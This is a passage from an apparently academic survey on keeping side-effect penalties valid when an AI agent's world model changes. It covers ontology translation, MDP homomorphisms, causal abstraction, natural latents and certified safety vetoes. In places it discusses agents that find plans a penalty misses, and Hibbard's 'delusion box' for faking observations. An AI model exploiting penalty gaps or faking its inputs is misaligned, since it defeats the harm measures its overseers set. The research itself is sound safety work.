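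The number 0.503 comes from the shape of the corridor and contains no evidence about where the object is, which weakens any defence of 2.515 as an average over two possibilities. It also concerns a slightly different question, which old cell the agent is in when it stands in the new middle cell. The other map, $\phi^{-1}$, gives the new cells that correspond to old cell 2, and it assigns the middle cell a probability of only 0.270. A penalty based on that map would be 1.35 there and 3.575 in new cell 2. The agent would then be even more willing to enter the middle cell, and neither cell would have the full penalty.

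De Blanc's goal was translated intact because it concerned an end cell, which has a sensor reading that no other cell shares. Designers of a penalty can't count on that, since they may need to protect something in the middle of the corridor.

De Blanc's method translates the value of one state, but a side-effect penalty compares two, and neither order of translating and comparing is satisfactory. Suppose an old model distinguished only whole and broken vases, and $\phi$ maps both "chipped" and "handle missing" to either one with equal probability. The penalty for breaking a vase is 5, and the agent knocks the handle off a chipped vase. If the program translates the feature first, the vase counts as half broken before and after, so the penalty is zero. If the program instead draws an old state separately for the actual outcome and for the baseline, the two differ half the time and the penalty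 averages 2.5. But an agent that leaves the chipped vase alone would then incur the same average penalty.

### Objects with the same structure

Matching by structure can also move a penalty to the wrong object without any blurring. Suppose an heirloom stands on the left of a shelf and a piece of junk on the right. They look alike, weigh the same and break the same way. A robot can push either one off, and its camera shows which side of the shelf is empty. The robot's old model records which object is which, because the owner once told it, and breaking the heirloom carries a penalty of 5. The new model also has two kinds of object, $\alpha$ on the left and $\beta$ on the right.

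One map matches $\alpha$ with the heirloom, and another matches it with the junk. To compare them, let $\pi$ be the matrix that exchanges the heirloom and the junk throughout the old model. Because the two objects behave alike, $\pi^{-1}T_0^x\pi = T_0^x$ for every action and $A_0\pi = A_0$. Replacing $\phi$ with $\pi\phi$, and $\phi^{-1}$ with $\phi^{-1}\pi^{-1}$, then gives

$$\phi^{-1}\pi^{-1}T_0^x\pi\phi = \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi, \qquad A_0\pi\phi = A_0\phi$$

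The other two terms of the objective also keep their values, because $\pi$ only reorders the rows and columns being compared. Both maps therefore fit equally well, and the random starting numbers determine which one the program finds. If it finds the second, the robot loses 5 for pushing off the junk and nothing for pushing off the heirloom.

An extra term that compares the agent's current beliefs in the two models would help choose between the maps, because only one of them puts the heirloom on the left. A single photograph in which the owner points to the heirloom might also help, provided the developers can describe it in both models. The name "heirloom" can't be used, since de Blanc requires the map to ignore names, and more data on how the objects move won't help either. Few pairs of objects are exactly alike, but if two are nearly alike, small errors in either model can determine which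 one gets the penalty.

Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this kind of symmetry object interchangeability. He treats it as an advantage, because an agent can use a smaller model if swapping two objects doesn't affect its task. The heirloom and the junk are interchangeable in this sense until someone adds a penalty that distinguishes them.

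De Blanc presents his method as a starting point, calling it ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. A model with 30 yes/no variables has about a billion states, so a map between two such models would have about $10^{18}$ entries. The method also assumes that the sensors and actuators stay the same. De Blanc leaves open how to handle new sensors and actuators, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models.

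### Translating features instead of states

A map between features can be far smaller than a map between states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use one in a theory of how to learn people's values from their feedback when they may misunderstand what an AI system has done. They describe each trajectory $\xi$, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, by a list of feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$. A person's valuation of the trajectory is a weighted sum of those strengths, $\langle \lambda(\xi), w\rangle$. Suppose that a second model describes the same trajectories by a different list, $\hat\lambda(\xi)$. A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix $\Psi$ that turns the second list into the first on every trajectory:

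$$\Psi \circ \hat\lambda = \lambda$$

If such a matrix exists, the weights carry over by simple algebra:

$$\langle \lambda(\xi), w\rangle = \langle \Psi\hat\lambda(\xi), w\rangle = \langle \hat\lambda(\xi), \Psi^T w\rangle$$

Take the robot with a weight of 3 on broken vases and 1 on dirty tiles. A new model counts cracked vases, shattered vases, muddy tiles and wet tiles. If a broken vase is one that has cracked or shattered, and a dirty tile is a muddy one, then

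$$\Psi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Psi^T \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The robot now loses 3 for a vase of either kind, 1 for a muddy tile and nothing for a wet one. But a linear translation can't express every old feature. For example, the feature "at least one vase is broken" has to equal 1 whether the new model counts one shattered vase or five, and no weighted sum of the counts does that. The new model would need a separate feature for it.

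Lang and Forré also allow for people's mistakes. Let $\epsilon(o)$ be the feature strengths that a person believes are present after seeing an observation $o$, and let $\hat\epsilon(o)$ be the corresponding list in the new model. The translation is *belief-compatible* if it also satisfies $\Psi\circ\hat\epsilon = \epsilon$. They prove (Theorem 3.5) that if a belief-compatible translation exists, then for any weights on the old features there are weights on the new ones that reproduce both the person's true valuation of every trajectory and the feedback they give on every observation. They then say that the new model *covers* the old one. The converse also holds if the theory does not restrict the old weights.

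Developers might therefore never have to write $\Psi$ down. They could fit new weights to the old feedback, as long as that feedback leaves only one possible valuation. Lang and Forré show how this can fail with an evaluator who judges four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one. The feedback is then equally consistent with a valuation that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding a piece of code in which the evaluator does notice the vulnerability removes the ambiguity. In the vase example, if people had judged only broken vases that shattered, their feedback would not determine the weight on cracked vases.

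Lang and Forré's main example has a symmetry much like the heirloom's. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and earns reward for pressing a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so a trajectory and its vertical mirror image look the same. An extra reward of 1 for pressing the button in one arrangement and −1 for pressing it in the mirror image would cancel out in everything the evaluator sees, so no amount of feedback would reveal it. Lang and Forré remove the ambiguity by assuming that people value mirror images equally. This assumption is sensible for a button but wrong for an heirloom and a lookalike, which people value differently.

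All of this assumes that $\Psi$ exists. Lang and Forré argue that a very capable neural network would probably have one, since other researchers have found that such networks represent many human concepts linearly, but their own work is theoretical.

### When a coarse penalty is exact

If the old model is a coarser version of the new one, the agent could keep computing its penalty in the old terms. Whether this gives the right answer depends on how the two models are related. Ravindran worked out conditions on this relationship for Markov decision processes, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning, in which each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities and earns a reward.

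His *MDP homomorphism* consists of a function $f$ from fine states to coarse ones and, for each fine state $s$, a function $g_s$ that matches the actions. In a grid that is symmetric about its diagonal, for example, going east from one cell can match going north from its mirror image. Unprimed symbols belong to the fine model and primed ones to the coarse model. The two conditions are

$$P'(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) = \sum_{t'':\, f(t'')=f(t)} P(s,a,t''), \qquad R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a)$$

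The first condition ensures that the coarse model gives the right probability of moving into each group of fine states, and the second ensures that matched actions earn the same reward. Ravindran proves that both models then have the same optimal value, and that an optimal policy for the coarse model is also optimal when the agent carries it back to the fine one. The proof uses induction on the number of steps. Rewards agree for a single step, and if values agree with $m-1$ steps left, the first condition makes them agree with $m$ steps left.

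If $R$ is the task reward minus the penalty, a penalty computed on the coarse model is exact under two requirements:

- Fine states that share a coarse state must have the same probabilities, under matching actions, of moving to each other coarse state.
- The real harm must be the same for all the fine states and actions that the map groups together.

The five-cell corridor fails the first requirement. If $f$ merges new cells 2 and 3, an agent moving right from cell 2 stays inside the merged cell, but an agent moving right from cell 3 leaves it. Every other way of merging two cells also fails, so no exact map onto the old corridor exists and some blurring was unavoidable. If the new model had instead added a lamp to each of the four cells, with no effect on movement, the first requirement would hold. A penalty on cell 2 would then apply whether the lamp was on or off, which would be correct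 for a vase but not for a photograph that fades only in the light.

The second requirement is the difficult one in practice because, after an update, the designers know the harm only in the old model's terms. They can define the new penalty as the old penalty of $f(s)$, and the equation for $R$ then holds automatically. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent finds the best plan for that translated penalty. No theorem about the models can establish whether the photograph fades in the light, because that depends on the photograph itself.

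A further limitation applies to agents that do not follow the coarse model's plan. According to *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the coarse model gives the exact value of any policy if that policy also acts alike in all the situations that the map merges. A robot's policy of entering cell 2 only when the lamp is on, for example, has no equivalent in a model without lamps. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) reports that values match for every policy the agent carries over from the coarse model.

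Later work has extended these results. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) proves that optimal values also match in continuous models, which is relevant to one of de Blanc's open questions. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that a linear relation between the two models' value functions preserves optimal policies.

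Ravindran's work is perhaps most useful when developers replace a detailed model with a smaller one. He describes an algorithm that first groups states and actions by reward. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of moving to some other group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. If the developers use only the task reward, the algorithm may merge states where a vase is whole with states where it is broken. If they include the penalty, it keeps actions with different total rewards apart. Grouping by task reward and penalty separately would be safer still, because an action with a reward of 5 and a penalty of 5 has the same total as one with neither. The smaller pond model could not have merged "clean" with "full" if its states and actions had been grouped this way.

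Sometimes neither model is a coarser version of the other. Ravindran proves that two models have an exact bisimulation if and only if some third model is a homomorphic image of both. If such a model exists, an old penalty can be translated through it, as long as it keeps the protected distinction.

Exact matches are rare, so Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, let the coarse model use weighted averages over each group. In one example they fold the four nearly symmetric quarters of a room into one. One region of the folded room becomes a place that the agent can enter with a probability of three quarters, although in the real room each spot is either open or blocked. They also limit how much the agent can lose by following the coarse model's best policy $\pi$ in the fine model:

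$$\lVert V^* - V^{\pi} \rVert \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_{r'}\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right)$$

$K_r$ is the largest error in the averaged reward and $K_p$ the largest error in the transition probabilities. $\delta_{r'}$ is the range of rewards in the coarse model, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a group contains one action with a penalty of 5 and one with no penalty, so the average penalty and $K_r$ are both 2.5. Even if the transitions are exact, with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 50, ten times the penalty. The bound allows for a mistake at every step, and the actual loss may be zero. Ravindran and Barto also point out that an approximate homomorphism exists between any two models, so finding one is not evidence of a good match.

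### Causal abstraction

Work on causal models offers a similar test for models with named variables. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, study models in which an equation determines each variable from the others and from random noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values. Let $\tau$ compute the coarse variables $Y$ from the fine variables $X$, and let $\omega$ match each allowed intervention $i$ on the fine model with one on the coarse model. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if

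$$P^{\,i}_{\tau(X)} = P_Y^{\,\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed } i$$

The left side is the distribution from intervening in the fine model and then summarising the result, and the right side is the distribution from making the matching intervention in the coarse model. If the two are equal, any penalty that is a function of $Y$ has the same expected value in both models.

Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol to illustrate a failure. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got contradictory results from different diets. The current view is that one component, LDL, is harmful and another, HDL, is protective, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart. Suppose an agent that plans meals has a penalty on changes in total cholesterol. A diet that raises LDL by 10 and lowers HDL by 10 leaves the total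 unchanged, so the agent correctly computes a penalty of zero even though the patient's risk goes up.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) makes explicit that exactness also depends on the list of allowed interventions. If every available diet changed LDL and HDL in the same proportion, total cholesterol would predict heart disease perfectly well for those diets. In an alarm-system example from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a coarse model is exact partly because the list leaves out interventions with no clear counterpart. For a penalty, the interventions are the agent's actions. A new model may reveal actions that the agent could not previously plan, such as changing LDL alone, and a match on the old actions does not guarantee a match on the new ones. In the standard case in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), the coarse model allows every intervention on its own variables,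 but the fine model's list may still omit something the agent can do.

Exact transformations are more reliable over repeated updates than Armstrong's natural refactorings. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a chain of exact transformations is exact, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends this to a broader class of interventions. If each update passes the test for all the agent's actions, the developers don't have to go back to the first model. However, Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that swapping the labels of variables is always an exact transformation. Like de Blanc's method, the test therefore can't detect a penalty that has moved from the heirloom to the junk.

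When a match is only approximate, *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) measures the error by comparing the two distributions for each intervention and weighting the interventions by a probability distribution that the modeller chooses. If a model is perfect for 99 actions and completely wrong for the one that drains the pond, equal weights give an average error of 0.01. For a side-effect penalty, the developers would do better to put most of the weight on actions that might affect a protected variable, or to look at the worst case.

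Even an exact transformation may not be enough for a penalty with an inaction baseline, because such a penalty compares what happened with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Suppose a vase has a one-half chance of breaking whether or not the robot acts. If the same gust of wind decides the outcome either way, the robot's action makes no difference and the penalty is always zero. If the action replaces the gust with an independent chance event, the actual and baseline outcomes differ half the time. In both scenarios, the vase breaks with probability one half whether or not the robot acts, so a test that checks each intervention separately would pass a coarse model that doesn't distinguish the two scenarios. To preserve the penalty, the two models would also have to agree on the joint probability of the actual and baseline outcomes.

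## Which protected variables are sure to have a counterpart in a new model?

Bisimulation and causal abstraction both compare two existing models. But designers choose which variables to protect before an update, when nobody knows what the next model will look like. It would help them to know which variables will have a counterpart in any new model that predicts well enough.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a new model has a counterpart for a protected variable. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the idea that two theories can predict exactly the same observations with entirely different hidden parts. Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse with two thermometers. One model has a hidden variable for the air temperature and predicts both readings from it. Another has no such variable and predicts the right-hand reading directly from the left-hand one. Both can give the same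 probability to every pair of readings, so no reading would be evidence for one over the other. A penalty for overheating the air is easy to write in the first model but has to be translated for the second.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such a translation must exist. They divide what the agent observes into at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as everything visible at each thermometer. Let $\Lambda$ be the protected variable in the old model and $\Lambda^*$ the hidden variables, or *latents*, of the new one. The translation depends on these conditions:

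- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about other observations.
- **Mediation.** The new latents explain the whole connection between the two parts, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda^*) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda^*)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda^*)$.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone reveals the protected variable, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

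If all of these hold, $\Lambda$ is a function of $\Lambda^*$. Mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent given any value of $\Lambda^*$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent given that value. By redundancy, they are always equal. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of $\Lambda^*$ determines a single value of $\Lambda$.

A *natural latent* is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that an old variable that satisfies mediation is a function of the new latents in every permitted new model if and only if it is a natural latent. The "only if" half has a short proof. A copy of $X_1$ always satisfies mediation, because $X_1$ can't vary with anything once it is fixed. A new model may therefore use $X_1$ as its latent, as the second greenhouse model does, so $\Lambda$ must be computable from $X_1$ alone.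 Another new model may use $X_2$, so $\Lambda$ must also be computable from $X_2$ alone.

Redundancy is the condition that matters for a penalty, because neither half of the argument needs the old variable to mediate. A scratch on the left thermometer is not redundant, because it can't be detected from the right thermometer. A new model whose only latent is a copy of $X_2$ would have no hidden variable from which to compute whether the left thermometer is scratched. That model might still predict camera images that show the scratch, and a program could compute the penalty from those, but the penalty would then depend on sensor readings, which de Blanc wanted to avoid.

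Redundancy depends only on the old variable and the observations, so designers can check it before any update. They could train one program to recognise the variable from $X_1$ and another to recognise it from $X_2$, and protect it with some confidence only if both succeed.

### From bits to penalties

Redundancy is rarely exact. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short of it with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable when another is known. For scale, a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. A variable $\Lambda$ is approximately redundant if $H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \epsilon$ for each part $X_j$.

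In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips the coin another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same median as the first, unless the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough argument gives about the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in doubt for about 6% of the possible biases, and for those biases the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

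The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and the mediation error is 0. The approximate theorem limits the median's remaining entropy, once the bias is known, to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual entropy is lower, about 0.04 bits by a normal approximation.

Now suppose the median is a protected variable with a weight of 20, and a new model records only the bias. A program has to guess the median from the bias. If it always picks the likelier answer, its error rate for a yes/no variable is at most half the remaining entropy in bits:

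$$P(\text{error}) \le \tfrac{1}{2} H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda^*) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.12 = 0.06$$

The weight of 20 is then misapplied by at most 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 per reading on average. The penalty uses two readings of the variable, one in the actual state and one in the baseline, so the limit for the whole penalty is 2.4. The normal approximation gives a lower error rate of about 1.3%, and an average misapplication of about 0.25 per reading.

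These averages are reassuring only if the agent meets coins at random. An agent that chooses its own coin can pick one with a bias of almost exactly one half, where the program's guess is wrong half the time and the average misapplication is 10. An agent can also end up choosing plans that the penalty misses without looking for them. Suppose 50 plans would all do the same harm, and the penalty misses each one independently with probability 0.06. The chance that it misses at least one is $1 - 0.94^{50}$, or about 95%. A missed plan scores 20 more than it should, so an agent comparing all 50 will tend to choose one.

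### Which variables pass?

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are almost independent once the temperature is known. A penalty on overheating a fish tank should therefore survive most changes of model. But this depends on the tank being at equilibrium. If the agent puts a powerful heater at one end, the water there can scald the fish before the other end warms up. The two ends then give different estimates, so "the temperature of the tank" could mean several things.

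The pond example has the same weakness, even though the theorem applies to it exactly. On the training ponds, high oxygen ($X_1$) always went with low nutrients ($X_2$). Either one is enough to tell whether the pond is clean, and they are independent once that is known, so "pond clean" is a natural latent with zero error. Any new model that explains the connection between oxygen and nutrients on those ponds must contain enough information to determine "clean". But the training distribution gives zero probability to the kind of pond that the fast plan produces, so the theorem doesn't determine the penalty for that plan.

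The contents of a single manuscript fail the redundancy condition in a simpler way. Let $X_1$ be the manuscript and $X_2$ the rest of the library. If nobody has copied or read the text, nothing else in the library reveals it. If the two parts are also unrelated in every other respect, a new model can satisfy mediation with no latents. If we divide the manuscript into pages, only the information they share becomes redundant. Any page may reveal that the text is in Latin, but the other pages don't reveal the words on page 12. A photograph stored elsewhere would make the words redundant, but it would also make losing the manuscript less serious, so the redundancy condition is easier to satisfy for things that already have a backup.

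A lasting object can be redundant across time instead of space. Wentworth and Lorell describe a system in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over a period and another part is thoroughly scrambled. The lasting part is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last. An intact vase seems to qualify, because its condition in the morning strongly predicts its condition in the evening.

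The penalty concerns rare cases that a new model can leave out. Suppose half the vases in the agent's records are whole in the morning, and one in a thousand of those breaks during the day. Knowing either the morning or the evening condition leaves about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about the other. Both pass, with a tenth of the coin's redundancy error. A new model could therefore keep "whole this morning" as its only variable for the vase. This variable differs from "whole this evening" in one case in 2,000, and all of those cases are breakages. If the penalty for breaking a vase during the day is attached to the morning variable, it will be zero each time the agent breaks one.

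Designers could do better by collecting data in which many vases break and dividing the room by place instead of time. When a vase falls, it leaves an empty shelf and shards on the floor, so the breakage can be inferred from either place. Any new model that explains the connection between shelf and floor would then have to represent the breakage. An agent that sweeps up the shards would remove this connection too, unless the data also included swept floors and some other trace of the damage.

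Even a variable that passes is only guaranteed to be *some* function of the new latents. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Likewise, even if the new model is guaranteed to be able to represent the heirloom, the agent still has to work out which of two similar objects should carry its penalty.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to models with many hidden variables at different levels. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep information in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Writing shared information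 once, in a notebook tagged with every question that needs it, reduces the total.

*Elementary condensation* gives an example in which a coin flip determines a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about the first two words requires four bits. The two words contain only three bits of information because they share a topic. With the topic in one notebook and each word's remaining choice in its own notebook, answering the question requires only those three bits. A *perfect* condensation achieves this minimum for every set of questions.

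Eisenstat proved that, for any given set of tags, all the notebooks with at least those tags together contain the same information in any two perfect condensations of the same material. Each condensation's collection can therefore be computed from the other's. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which a single notebook holds everything the observations share.

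In the example, the topic is redundant across the words, but the choice between "cat" and "dog" in the second word isn't, so the theorem on natural latents covers only the topic. Condensation's agreement theorem also covers the choice, because condensation requires that the notebooks tagged with a word suffice to rebuild that word. Designers could similarly protect the manuscript by putting "what does page 12 contain?" on the list of questions that any new model must answer, though the variable would then survive because the designers insisted on it. Demski thinks the items on this list are best understood as questions of interest, and they may include variables that people already believe in.

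If a condensation is imperfect, information about one concept may leak into its neighbours. Eisenstat's more general theorem allows for this by recovering a concept from a somewhat larger group of notebooks. A penalty might then have to depend on several new variables where the old model had one.

Demski lists serious limits. Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and the theory counts the effort of fetching information but not of computing with it. The theory also assumes, slightly artificially, that visitors ask several questions together, and it gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation. *Elementary condensation* reports that the score ranks several ways of extracting concepts from small language models sensibly, but the experiments didn't test whether two representations with good scores agree.

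### Objections to natural abstractions

Natural latents are part of a research programme based on John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on roughly the same summaries of the world. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the candidate meanings. If the hypothesis were true, designers could expect most ordinary concepts to survive an update, even without a proof that they would.

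*Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan) distinguishes this hypothesis from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of such summaries. It also formalises proofs of several of the programme's earlier results, but criticises the programme's progress, relevance to AI alignment and research methods. The distinction matters for penalties because a theorem about natural latents applies to any new model that satisfies mediation and agreement, but can't show that real systems satisfy them. A small model that leaves out the connection between shelf and floor breaks mediation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it represents broken vases. An update that improves predictions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ breaks agreement. Designers can reduce the second problem by choosing parts of the world that the old model already predicted well.

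Another objection is that the observer makes some of the choices that are supposed to be natural. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the convergence hypothesis and acknowledges an earlier, similar post that calls natural abstractions observer-dependent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on some way of dividing their observations into parts, but the division they choose can change which variable they share. For the same vase in the same room, the shared variable is "whole this morning" if the designers divide the room by time and "broken" if they divide it by place. The theorem still holds, but designers have to choose a division under which the harm itself is redundant.

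The history of science gives mixed evidence on whether a variable will have a counterpart in a new model. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that human groups on different continents have independently formed similar concepts, but that the boundaries and even the identities of scientific concepts have repeatedly changed. It proposes treating concepts as the product of competing explanations, which can split or merge as experience accumulates. A penalty on a familiar object is probably safer than one on a quantity that scientists are still revising, but familiarity is weak evidence about the rare cases on which a penalty depends.

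### Certificates for every decision

A limit on average error still allows rare bad decisions. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, instead certifies every decision in a small simulated world. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should relate to people as a mother does to her child. The simulated agent has its own task, but when people nearby ask for water, it must serve them within two steps. The water may be poisoned.

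A learned measure gives each available action a value between 0 and 1. The target is 1 if the agent can still avoid all harm after the action, 0.2 if the least harm it can guarantee is a missed request, and 0 if that least harm is a poisoning. The agent may take only actions with a value of at least one half. If no action qualifies, it must take one with the highest value. This rule is a veto rather than a subtracted penalty, so no task reward can outweigh it. The measure's input for each action is one of 27 *roles*, which cover whether someone needs help, the state of the water, the time left and how the action relates to the person.

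Balogh's Theorem 5 gives conditions under which 27 values certified in one world remain valid in others with more people:

- Actions with the same role do the same immediate harm in every world.
- They lead to the same sets of next roles, grouped by the situation that might follow. The grouping matters because an agent can choose among the actions in one situation, but can't choose which of several possible situations it ends up in.
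- The same sets of available roles occur in every world, including the one used for certification. Any situation without a harmless option offers both a missed request and a poisoning.

Balogh checked a measure trained with two people in worlds of up to 128 people and found that it permitted no unsafe action in 144,646 combinations of situation and action. He then deliberately broke the conditions. With two steps left, the agent can safely spend one on its own task if one person has asked for clean water, but if two people have asked, it will then have time to serve only one of them. The old roles record only one of the requests, so they don't distinguish the two situations. In the smallest version of this world, the old values permitted eight unsafe actions.

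Further training may also change the values, and Proposition 2 describes how far they can move without affecting a decision. Harmless roles must stay at or above one half and harmful roles below it, and where every option does harm, a missed request must rank above a poisoning. The tables of values that meet these requirements form a convex set, so if the current table and the training target are both in the set, moving every value the same fraction of the way towards the target keeps the table in it. The values could change from 1, 0.2 and 0 to 1, 0.4 and 0.25 without changing any decision. But if the value for a missed request stayed at 0.21 while the value for poisoning rose to 0.25, the agent would choose poisoning whenever it had no harmless option.

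Theorem 7 allows the network's hidden activations to change as well. Developers prepare a list of protected examples, each labelled as permitted or forbidden. After every proposed training step, a program looks for a new *readout*, a set of weights that turns the activations into a judgement. The readout must get every label right by a margin $m$, and the length of its weight vector may not exceed $B$. If no such readout exists, the program tries progressively smaller steps, and if none of those works it keeps the old network. Let $\rho$ be the distance from zero to the convex hull of the activation vectors, after reversing the sign of those with a forbidden label. A suitable readout exists exactly when

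$$B\rho \ge m$$

As a harmful and a harmless action become harder to tell apart in the activations, $\rho$ shrinks, and the program eventually has to reject the change. Balogh tested this by training three networks to represent harmless and harmful speech as similarly as possible. The protected networks kept every required judgement. In one run, the program accepted 48 changes to the hidden layer and rejected the other 72. Without repairs to the readout, the three networks made up to 18, 6 and 4 wrong judgements.

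This is a stronger guarantee than a small average error, but it comes from rejecting any update that would break it. If developers want to replace the whole network, they can apply the same test to the new one, but they can't try a smaller step if it fails. Balogh notes that the certificate also preserves a table just as well if the table was wrong to begin with.

The guarantees assume a correct model of what each action leads to, a description of harm supplied by people, a complete list of roles, and an update rule and veto that the agent can't alter. The roles must stay fixed while everything else changes, so the certificate doesn't cover an update that splits or merges them. Balogh calculated that, of the 351 ways to merge two of the 27 roles, 182 combine a harmless role with a harmful one, 3 make the required ranking impossible, and the remaining 166 still allow correct decisions. In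 the simulation, the developers supply the roles by hand. Balogh leaves open whether a large model that receives language or other raw observations forms such a description internally.

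## How could the protected variable be found inside a new model?

Balogh's developers know where to find each role because they wrote it. A large model learns its own variables, so even when some function of them certainly corresponds to the protected variable, someone still has to find that function. Arbital introduces this problem with diamond because few goals are defined so precisely. If nobody can keep an agent aimed at carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, there is little hope of doing it for less precisely defined goals.

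### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital gives two reasons programmers might fail to define diamond for an agent. With an *unknown substrate*, they don't know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but physicists may yet find that quarks are made of something else. AIXI-atomic had this problem. With an *unknown representation*, the programmers know exactly what diamond is but can't find it in the agent's model.

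AIXI shows how hard it can be to find a variable in an unknown representation. It considers every program that predicts its webcam. Its programmers can interpret each program's output because it has to match the webcam's format, but nothing fixes the meaning of the intermediate steps. In Arbital's most extreme example, a program makes its predictions by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation has a motive to predict the webcam. To count real diamonds, the programmers would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and work out what its members think about diamonds.

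For side-effect penalties, not knowing how a new model represents things is probably a bigger problem than not knowing what those things are made of. The owner of a vase knows what a broken vase is, and no discovery about quarks will change that. According to Arbital, a more efficient representation will probably cause trouble before new physics does. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels and use whichever suits the job, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. A household robot might treat a vase as one solid object when it plans a route and as a mesh of surfaces when it grasps something. If an update lets it plan routes with the mesh as well, the solid objects may disappear from the model even though nobody has learned anything new about vases, and a penalty defined on those objects would stop working.

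Arbital calls the repair *utility rebinding* and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it. This seems too strong, since de Blanc had published one, though it doesn't reliably give the results common sense would. The Arbital article also suggests several routes that don't depend on matching the old model with the new one.

### Restricting the agent to models that people can inspect

AIXI's programmers can't find diamond in its world model because AIXI accepts any program as an explanation. They could allow only models written in a language of objects, causal relations and categories. The simplest accurate model in that language might then include diamond as, say, category 803,844, and a program could search the list of categories for it. Arbital's basic example of such a language is the dynamic Bayesian network, in which each variable depends on specified others at the same time step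 or the one before. A phrase like "the cause of this picture" has a definite meaning in such a network, but not in an arbitrary program.

A language rich enough to describe the world can usually describe a computer too, so the best model might be a network that simulates some other program. Diamond would then be a pattern inside that program, with no category of its own. This is roughly what happened to AIXI-atomic, even though its language was fully inspectable. A penalty could fail in the same way without any obvious sign. The list of categories might still include vases, but if the model stored its real information about vases elsewhere, that category would stay empty and the penalty would be zero.

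### Searching each new model for a match

Designers could also write a description of what they want to protect and search each new model for something that fits it. Arbital describes carbon as, roughly, a thing made of six smaller things of one kind, close to six of a second kind and six of a third. Diamond is then carbon in which each atom shares some of these parts with four others, arranged in a tetrahedron. The search program doesn't need to know the category number in advance, so the designers can run it again after every update. They need to understand the new model's language well enough to guess how it would represent such a description.

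Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, designed agents along these lines for a different reason. Ring and Orseau had argued that many kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", a device that alters an agent's observations, to show themselves whatever earned the most reward. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes its utility from the model instead of from the observations. Because the designers can't know the learned model in advance, they write the utility function in terms of *specifications*, which the agent later matches to structures in the model. A specification can be a text description, an image, a sound or a table of numbers. For example, an agent might earn 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the designers would specify John Smith by his name, address, appearance and photographs. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching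 algorithms exist and doesn't describe them.

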